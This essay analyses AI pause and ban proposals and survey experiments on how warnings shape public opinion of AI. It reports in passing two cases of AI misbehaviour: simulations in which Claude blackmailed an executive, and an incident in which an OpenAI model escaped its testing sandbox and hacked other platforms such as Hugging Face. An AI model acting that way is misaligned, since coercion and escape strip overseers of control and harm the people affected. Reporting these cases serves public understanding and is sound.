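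### From six months to decades

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months, covering only systems more powerful than GPT-4. "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general", the signatories wrote. They wanted researchers to use the time to write shared safety rules and to make existing systems more accurate and trustworthy. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

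Parts of the letter are less modest. The signatories wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems only when "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable, but they set no date for meeting that standard. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause, but did not say how long it should last. They listed human cloning, altering the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples of technologies that society had "hit pause on", although few people think of eugenics as merely paused.

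The institute's FAQs give a better example. In the 1970s scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and then resumed most of the work. Biotechnology flourished afterwards.

The AI pause never happened. Six months after the letter calling for it, Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop.

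Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the alignment problem for more than twenty years. In a Time article quoted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. He noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

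Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI that learns only biology and biotechnology and never becomes able to talk or plan. But if the exception complicated matters at all, he wrote, "I would immediately jettison that proposal". Of the texts on AI, this one leaves the least room for useful systems.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. An introductory note says that "innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement calls for a global ban rather than a temporary pause like the one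 proposed in 2023.

Even so, the ban could end. The signatories didn't say who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support is enough, so a government could lift the ban after five years or keep it for a century without departing from the text.

Countries have agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons, which MIRI researchers cite as a precedent for stopping a technology early. So a critic in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* was wrong, taken literally, to object that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". But nobody can say at what point ordinary work on a better chatbot becomes work on superintelligence, and the *Statement* contains no guidance on this.

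### Bans with exceptions

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like present methods. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that a ban on advanced AI research need not "take away modern chatbots or shut down the self-driving car industry". ChatGPT would stay, though it "wouldn't change quite so often". They favour exceptions for medical AI if it has proper oversight and avoids "dangerous generality". In another part of the supplement, *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they answer no, because they worry about later systems.

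The two also complain that governments regulate most technology too much, so they aren't hostile to technology in general. They think that the US Food and Drug Administration kills more people by delaying drugs than it saves, and that regulation all but destroyed the American nuclear industry.

MIRI's researchers have turned the ban into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its limits depend on how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, it takes to train a model:

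- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and either country's inspectors can refuse.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.

The body that runs the agreement "may authorize specific carveouts" for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, and may let these exceed the upper limit. The protection for medical AI is therefore discretionary, and the United States and China, the initial members of the governing council, could each veto an exception.

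Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in the main text of their proposal that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and could last for decades. They would lift its restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed on how to control superintelligence, and the world had controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

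In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would "close the Gates" to systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans. Developers could still build what he calls Tool AI, which includes very capable narrow systems, general systems that answer questions without acting on their own, and general systems below superhuman level. He would cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. He leaves open the possibility of developing AI beyond these limits once scientists know how to do so safely and humanity has decided to.

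A later proposal combines a ban with milder measures. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Mustafa Suleyman, repeats the two conditions of the *Statement* almost word for word. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles. Most concern ordinary products. Chatbots, for example, would have to pass tests before release, as drugs do, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Highly autonomous systems would need an independent review before anyone developed them. The signatories praise "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" in the preamble.

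### The defence, premise by premise

People who make these proposals say that they leave beneficial AI alone. Spelt out, their defence has four premises:

1. The proposals restrict only the most capable general systems and the work that leads to them.
2. The AI tools that benefit people do not have to be systems of that kind.
3. Officials can tell useful tools from dangerous systems, so that a rule against the dangerous ones does not catch the useful ones.
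4. Any benefits that only the restricted systems could bring can wait until it is safe to build them.

The texts mostly support the claim that the restrictions are narrow. Every AI proposal since 2023 except Yudkowsky's article in Time explicitly allows useful systems or AI development in general. But the restrictions cover more than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Scher and colleagues would cap computing below the amount companies have already used. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the cap about four times over, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times.

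Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. On their figures, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. In a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22, and anybody could then train it without permission. They conclude that limits on computing will fail unless governments also stop researchers from finding better methods. They hope to keep these restrictions on research narrow, but admit that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

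Critics see a long ban as the start of a slippery slope. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* reports that two of them, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, fear that enforcing it would take a global police state, because better methods could eventually make AGI possible on a personal computer. The essay replies that regulating one industry has not stopped progress in others. That is reassuring about medicine and energy, but less so about AI research, which the limits would directly restrict.

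### Where useful and dangerous systems overlap

The defence works best for narrow tools. A program that reads mammograms cannot write software or make plans, and improving it only makes it better at finding cancer. Aguirre notes in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, that systems for recognising images need far less computing than the ones he wants to stop. A ban on frontier models would not stop hospitals from using the mammogram program or its makers from training a better one.

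The treaty proposal describes its definition of AI as "possibly too broad" and says it should be refined to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. Software that reads mammograms is a form of image recognition, so the current definition could cover it. The limits on computing would protect such software in practice, but a hospital might reasonably want the treaty to exempt it explicitly.

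A narrow tool can also be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's FAQs mention a 2022 experiment that showed a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead. A halt on giant general-purpose models would not cover that model, which needs controls of its own.

General-purpose models are much harder to sort, because the kind of model that the warnings are about also has useful abilities. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reported that he found the proof with the company's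 model, Claude.

The protein work still gives Aguirre some support. Specialised biology models usually do this job, and they helped OpenAI's models to supply sequences and choose candidates. A world with only Tool AI would still have protein design. The proof is a harder case for him, because no specialised tool had managed it. It was also written as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. MIRI lists computer programming first among the subjects that would make an AI dangerous soonest. At least in this case, the benefit came from a skill that worries the people who warn about AI.

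MIRI sets out the problem most clearly in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*. It suggests that a developer who wanted an AI that knew only medicine could have a weak AI extract the bare facts from the medical literature, leaving out everything about human psychology, programming and the wider world, and then train a second AI on those facts alone. MIRI thinks this system might produce cures for cancer before it showed any warning sign. But it says some medical problems call for general intelligence, so a system that keeps getting better at medicine "will eventually get generally smarter and smarter and smarter". MIRI would prefer that nobody tried this, and would trust only a handful of people to run the project.

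This limits the exception that Yudkowsky and Soares offer for medical AI. The exception covers software that reads scans and probably many tools for finding drugs, but not a system that could do the work of a whole medical research institute, which is what many people hope for when they talk about AI curing disease. Useful abilities can be separated from dangerous ones in less capable systems, but this becomes harder as systems become more capable.

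Autonomy is not a fixed feature of a trained model, because a developer can connect a model that answers questions to other software and let it act. This weakens a reply Aguirre could make, that generality and intelligence are dangerous only in combination with autonomy, and that a brilliant system which only answers questions is still a tool. Aguirre himself answers "a clear...maybe" when he asks whether society could manage powerful tools at all, and he accepts that systems with two of his three features would need "major efforts to manage".

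Rules based on computing power cannot measure autonomy or usefulness either. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computing power instead. That limit will sometimes block models it was not meant to stop. ESM3, a model of proteins that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train, according to the company. It is a tool for biologists, and under the draft treaty nobody could train another like it without an exception.

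### What a halt would keep and what it would forgo

A halt at today's level would preserve more than critics sometimes imply. Hospitals, businesses and private users could keep using the models they have, and it takes years to work out how best to use a new technology. Yudkowsky and Soares say that existing models alone would bring more change than earlier generations saw in their lifetimes. Companies could keep making small and specialised models, and money now spent on scale might be spent on reliability.

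The promise that existing models would stay becomes weaker the longer a halt takes to arrive. Scher and colleagues say that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe, or could do much of the work of AI research by itself, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models.

A halt would forgo the next generation of general-purpose models and whatever they could do. Suppose laboratories had stopped at GPT-4 in March 2023 and never resumed. The world would still have chatbots and programs that read mammograms, but it would almost certainly not have the proof of the Riemann hypothesis or general models that design proteins. If the laboratories had stopped for six months and then carried on as before, the world would probably have had both about half a year later.

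Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a ban would sacrifice some safe progress, because AI could become more useful for a while before it became deadly. They reply that society "is mostly not clamoring" for that progress. Aguirre takes the loss more seriously. He accepts that cures would come more slowly and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants", since medicine already has plenty of clever researchers and needs better instruments for them.

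Critics can reasonably doubt the "almost". After a drug is discovered, companies still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. General-purpose AI workers might speed up all of these steps as well as discovery, whereas a tool for predicting protein shapes helps only with discovery. If so, the systems that Aguirre would shut out could matter more for health than the specialised tools he would allow.

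### Abandonment of what, and for how long

None of these proposals would abandon AI as a whole. Only Joy's clearly counts as abandonment, because he wanted people to permanently give up some kinds of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, though he never specified exactly which kinds. Bostrom proposed changing the order and speed of development. The March 2023 letter asked a few companies to pause one activity for at least six months, and only its open-ended standard for resuming could have made the pause much longer.

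The *Statement on Superintelligence* and the *Declaration* would ban one class of system that does not yet exist. The ban would amount to abandonment only if nobody could ever show that superintelligence is safe. It would then be permanent, and the signatories would presumably say that it should be. Aguirre's proposal to close the Gates is similar but broader, because it would also exclude AGI.

MIRI's proposals come closest to the abandonment that critics fear. They would stop the development of frontier models, perhaps for decades, including many that would have turned out to be harmless and useful. The draft treaty sets conditions for ending the halt, and Yudkowsky's "indefinite" moratorium of 2023 was meant to last until somebody solved the safety problem, so neither amounts to abandonment. But if a halt lasted thirty years, a new drug that depended on the halted models would come too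 late for a patient who needed it in ten.

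## Experiments on how warnings change opinions of AI

Survey experiments can test the first two steps of the charge, that warnings raise fear of AI and that this fear spreads to useful tools. Several teams have tested the first step since 2024, but hardly anyone has tested the second.

### Eight pages of catastrophe

One experiment came close to testing both, largely by accident. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers react differently when a text describes AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks". It found very little difference. To check that a single reading session could change anybody's mind at all, the researchers also gave 100 Americans a set of frightening articles, which they called the Doomsday packet.

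The packet contained seven or eight pages of excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive. They included a warning that AI may soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and had no background in computer science. They answered questions about AI, read the packet, took a comprehension test and then answered more questions. Hou and colleagues dropped anyone who failed the test, which left 97 people.

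Reading the packet lowered people's average rating of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing by 0.32. The first drop is a tenth of the scale's range and the second is slightly less, so most people probably changed their answer by one point or not at all.

Hou and colleagues weighed this evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results would be under two rival hypotheses:

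BF = probability of the results if the reading changed views ÷ probability of the results if it changed nothing

A Bayes factor above 1 favours a change, and one below 1 favours no change. Hou and colleagues counted factors between one third and 3 as inconclusive. They treated factors above 3 as moderate evidence of a change and those above 10 as strong evidence, while factors below one third and one tenth were moderate and strong evidence of no change. A Bayes factor can support the conclusion that there was no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. However, researchers must state beforehand how large an effect they would expect if there were one. Hou and colleagues assumed a spread of possible effects centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the scale.

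The factor was 147,324 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. The first number means that the evidence that opinions moved is overwhelming, not that they moved far.

Hou and colleagues also combined six questions about AI replacing people into one score. Here, by contrast, the results were seven times as probable if the packet had no effect as if it had one. Two of the six questions asked whether, in 10 to 20 years, participants would rather have an AI system than a human doctor manage their treatment, and whether they would want AI systems to be children's main teachers. Someone defending the warnings could cite this as evidence that fear of catastrophe does not spread to medicine and education.

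This result is weak evidence because the combined score mixes different kinds of question. The other four questions asked what AI will be able to do, such as whether it will replace human experts, and some of those answers moved in the opposite direction. The share of people who preferred an AI doctor fell by six percentage points and the share who preferred AI teachers fell by four, but the share who expected AI to replace experts rose by nine. These changes largely cancel out in the combined score. The doctor and teacher questions were also inconclusive on their own. The six-point fall represents about five of the 86 people whose answers to the doctor question counted, so it is compatible with either no spillover or a fair amount.

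The other weakness is that Hou and colleagues compared the packet's readers only by their answers before and after reading it. Some of the change could come from answering the survey twice or from guessing what the researchers wanted. Hou and colleagues assigned people to five groups at random, so the other four groups, who read neutral articles about AI, provide a rough check. In those groups, the average rating of AI's effect on society rose by about 0.1, so the change among the packet's readers differed from the change in the neutral groups by about half a point.

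By the same comparison, the warnings probably increased fear of losing control of AI, even though agreement fell slightly among people who read them. The questions asked after the reading were more extreme than those asked before it (one asked whether humans might become unable to turn an advanced AI off, for instance), and agreement fell in every group. It fell by 0.14 among people who had read the warnings and by between 0.29 and 0.75 in the other groups.

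### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a larger set of three experiments, which had a proper comparison group. The experiments took place in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific. Most were American, and 1,500 were British. The comparison group saw no headlines. Each of the other groups saw five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone similar across groups.

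The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this rise was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

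This is good evidence for the first half of step 1. Reading a few headlines was enough to make people think AI is more dangerous, and the effect replicated in a new sample. But the effect was small, and rating what AI could do isn't quite the same as fearing it. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

Another experiment, by Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen (Science Communication, 2025), measured support for developing AI and had a similar result. Hou and colleagues cite it as evidence that stressing AI's risks can shape how people see the technology, and it was part of their reason for using frightening articles.

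*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment on a nationally representative sample, compared a text that presented AI as social progress with one that presented it as a Pandora's box. People who read the progress text were more supportive of AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it. Illustrations of menacing film robots made no difference. The main weakness is that comparing an optimistic text with a pessimistic one does not show which of them changed people's minds.

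### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test a different complaint, that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI causes now. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Other critics add that such talk suits technology companies by drawing attention away from what their products already do.

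We would expect people to worry less about the AI systems around them if warnings about extinction distract them, and more if the warnings stigmatise AI. A critic who claims both effects needs to explain when each occurs.

The results on present harms were mixed:

- **Ability to cause present harms.** People who had read about existential risk rated this 0.18 higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment. In the third the rise was 0.12, which was not significant after correction, and there was no clear change on a ten-point scale.
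- **Likelihood of present harms.** This rose by 0.36 on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, again not significantly after correction, and hardly changed in the third.
- **Impact of present harms, if they occur.** This fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale in the second experiment, just missing significance after correction. In the third it rose by a negligible 0.11.

The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur in a larger sample. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

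*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, written from the side of those who warn, goes further and calls the distraction claim "simply" untrue. A survey can't establish that much. It can show that people worry about extinction and deepfakes at the same time, but not how newspapers with limited space or ministries with limited staff divide their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

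The institutional version of the claim needs its own evidence, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps in what critics have offered. Critics say, for example, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. The paper argues that the reverse may be true, because ChatGPT attracted interest and money, and the resulting rush to build AI made more people worry about where it would lead. Even if the talk did increase investment, critics would still have to show that the investment drew attention away from present harms. The paper concedes that warnings could distract if they are very abstract, concern only systems that do not exist yet and explicitly play down current harms.

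The 0.18 effect is the most interesting result for the charge that concern about existential risk stigmatises or abandons beneficial technology. People who had read only about existential risk came away thinking AI more capable of ordinary harms too, a small spillover from future systems to present ones. The effect shrank in the third experiment, so it may not be real. It also concerns belief in harms such as bias and misinformation, and someone can believe in those and still be happy for software to check a medical scan.

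### Fear, hope and an evening at Harvard

Opinions depend on a warning's tone as well as its content. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about catastrophic risk from AI raised people's sense of the danger more than a hopeful one did. The hopeful message raised support for regulation more, partly because it made people more confident that regulation would work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Both messages made people more likely to say they would look for more information and discuss the subject, though such intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. If the finding about hope holds up, campaigners who want regulation don't need to frighten people as much as possible.

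Opinions shifted much more at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reported that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

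The jump in the median exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people who completed both surveys gave the same answer twice. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

These 89 were a very unusual audience, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title and 93 per cent of them agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median answer of 5 per cent to a similar question. The Harvard experiment had no comparison group, the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results, and some of the audience may have felt they ought to report more concern after hearing him.

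Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to show that experts become less worried, but the pattern suggests that warnings mainly affect people who are new to them. If so, warnings may add less fear as the arguments become familiar.

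These results don't show whether the fear lasts, because Hou and colleagues, Hoes and Gilardi, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions in the same sitting as the warning. Step 1 requires people to still be more afraid weeks later, and there is no experimental evidence for or against that.

Experiments also ensure that participants read the warning, but in ordinary life people may never see it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides connected with chatbots.

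### Jobs and children beat extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want stronger rules on AI and take the risk of extinction seriously. In their paper, they ask why three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

An October 2025 study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can mark everything as important.

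Overall, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six.

The method only ranks messages against one another. Nobody in the test saw a neutral text for comparison, so even the lowest-ranked message could have alarmed everyone who read it. The result therefore doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, who found that existential warnings change beliefs. People can come to believe that AI is more dangerous without wanting to sign a petition.

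Events can make warnings of AI catastrophe more persuasive. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests that Engagious, an American research firm, ran in July and August 2026. Conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to register their reactions while they listened to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to justify concern about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", a closed testing environment, and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

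Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face incident before turning to catastrophe and regulation. But participants in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They also reacted badly to an optimistic script and did not believe its claims about rapidly improving health and longevity. That reaction could be a sign of stigma, as critics might argue, or equally ordinary suspicion of a sales pitch. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, so these findings are suggestive at best.

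The most striking effect on support for a ban came from a text about deception in election campaigns, not extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) randomly assigned 1,985 Americans to read about different uses of AI by political campaigns, or to read nothing. One group read about deceptive uses, such as faked videos and bots posing as ordinary citizens. Participants then said whether they agreed that all work on "powerful AI systems", and all use of them, should stop at once and stay banned for now. Of those who had read about deception, 38 per cent agreed, compared with 29 per cent of those who had read nothing.

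A second experiment, with 4,451 people, tested whether voters would punish a party for such tricks. They did not, but Democrats again became more supportive of a halt, whichever party was to blame. Jungherr and colleagues worry that parties can deceive voters without being punished, while the backlash falls on the technology and could lead to rules that stifle useful applications.

This looks much like what the charge describes, because people read about one misuse of AI and then supported a halt that went far beyond election campaigns. But the warning was about faked videos, while the question was about "powerful AI systems", and many people may not count a program that reads mammograms as one. Participants also read only short descriptions and gave their opinions straight away, so the effect could fade, or grow if people saw such stories every week.

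### Choosing messages for their effect

Extinction also did poorly in the British message tests that Andrew Ng cited when he complained about groups trying to turn people against AI. The paper by Trippenbach and colleagues gives his complaint some support. They want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, among others, but advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children because those subjects mobilise people. They also recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be". Such stories may give people a false idea of how often the harm happens.

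Engagious dropped the argument that AI is making people "dumber" after it did badly because users didn't think it applied to them. The replacement argument, that AI is "dehumanizing", scored much better. Engagious does not discuss in its summary whether the new claim is truer than the old one.

Trippenbach and colleagues published their paper four months before Ng's letter, but it contains a defence against criticism like his. They argue that politicians respond to what voters care about, and that if voters don't care, industry lobbyists will decide the outcome. They also say that people already have these worries. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. One of the two groups of voters they most want to reach is what they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites", which suggests they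 aren't trying to turn people against technology.

Testing messages is also ordinary practice. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans to find better ways of explaining AI's effects on society. Such research can help people communicate true things clearly. For instance, replacing three executives' opinions with the Hugging Face incident made the Engagious script more persuasive and gave listeners better evidence.

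Ng's argument is strongest where the stated reason for a policy differs from the real one. If campaigners want a limit on frontier models because they fear extinction but argue for it on the grounds of unemployment, voters cannot judge whether the policy suits its purpose. Such a limit might do very little to protect jobs. His argument is weaker if he means that these groups want people to reject AI altogether. The policies that Engagious tested included testing AI systems for risks, reporting incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies, none of which would take away useful tools.

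The message tests also complicate the charge that concern about existential risk stigmatises beneficial technology. Their results give campaigners a reason to warn less about extinction and more about chatbots, children and work. Those warnings concern products that people already use, so they seem more likely than warnings about superintelligence to put people off ordinary AI.

### Does the fear reach useful tools?

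People trust AI less than other kinds of science even without a recent warning about it. In the spring of 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani randomly assigned 1,491 people from a nationally representative American panel to read about either advances in AI or other scientific advances (*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, 2025). Each person read three texts, on language, medicine and dating. In the medical texts, the AI group read about a program that detects cervical cancer in images, and the other group read about an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer.

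Trust in the AI advance was lower in all three fields, by 1.22 standard deviations for dating, 0.75 for language and 0.23 for medicine. Nikolova and Angrisani estimated that a lack of excitement accounted for about half of the gap in medicine, and fear for less than a tenth.

These figures are modest evidence against spillover. A year after the pause letter, Americans were nearly as willing to trust a cancer-detecting program as a new cancer treatment, and their distrust had little to do with fear. But one text concerned diagnosis and the other treatment, so AI was not the only difference between them. The estimates of what caused the gap also rest on correlations between answers people gave at the same time. And because nobody read a warning, the experiment cannot show what effect one would have had.

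Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, asked about intended behaviour. They showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive accounts made people more optimistic about that effect, less keen on regulation and more willing to have the government subsidise AI-enabled technology. But environmental effects are a very different subject from extinction, and people do not always do what they say they intend to.

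The table shows how close each study came to measuring whether people would use a tool.

| Study | What people read or heard | Outcome closest to using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Articles on catastrophic risk | Preferring an AI doctor or teacher in 10 to 20 years |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines on existential risk | Feelings towards AI, and ratings of its ability to do good |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and debate on extinction | None |
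| Trippenbach and colleagues | Short campaign messages | None |
| Jungherr and colleagues | Accounts of AI deception in elections | Support for halting the development and use of powerful AI |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | News of AI advances, without a warning | Trust in a cancer-detecting program |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Accounts of AI's environmental effects | Intentions |

Only Hou and colleagues both warned people about catastrophe and asked whether they would prefer AI in medicine or teaching, and the question was about a choice they might face in 2040. None of the experiments gave people a real AI tool to accept or refuse after they read about extinction.

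Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign patients to read about extinction, errors in medical software, or something unrelated, and then offer each patient an AI check of a real scan. Repeating the offer a month later would show whether any effect lasted. If half of the patients would normally accept, about 1,600 people per group would give a good chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points. The total would be 4,800 people, the same number that Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.

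## Rising public concern and rising use of AI tools

If warnings about existential risk scare people away from AI, polls should show fear rising as the warnings spread (step 1 of the charge), and people should use AI tools less than they otherwise would (step 3). Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021, but they have also started using it far more.

### Fourteen points in under eight months

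The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked adults in the United States every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37 per cent were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. The share rose to 52 per cent in 2023 and has hardly changed since. In June 2026 it was again 52 per cent, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, half the 2021 figure.

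Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the dates of the surveys before and after the jump in concern. The first ran from 12 to 18 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second from 31 July to 6 August 2023. In between, ChatGPT became famous, OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction.

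The jump therefore fits the critics' account, in which the warnings frightened people. It could equally have happened because people saw that ChatGPT could do their children's homework and became worried on their own. Without more information, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed to the change between the two surveys. A comparison group would help, but ChatGPT and the warnings reached the whole country in the same few months. ChatGPT's abilities also prompted some of the warnings and made them easier to believe, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

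Warnings about AI continued after 2023, including *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the *Statement on Superintelligence* in the autumn of 2025. Yet the share of Pew respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. If each new warning had added lasting fear, that share should have risen. However, Pew asks only which feeling is stronger, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

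The flat total also combines opposite trends in different age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups lived through the same warnings, so the warnings alone do not explain the difference well. Expectations about work fit the rise among under-30s better, since the share of them who think AI will lead to fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent between 2024 and 2026.

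Answers to other questions have fluctuated. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. YouGov asks people how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43 per cent that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36 per cent in a late 2024 survey reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It then rose from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

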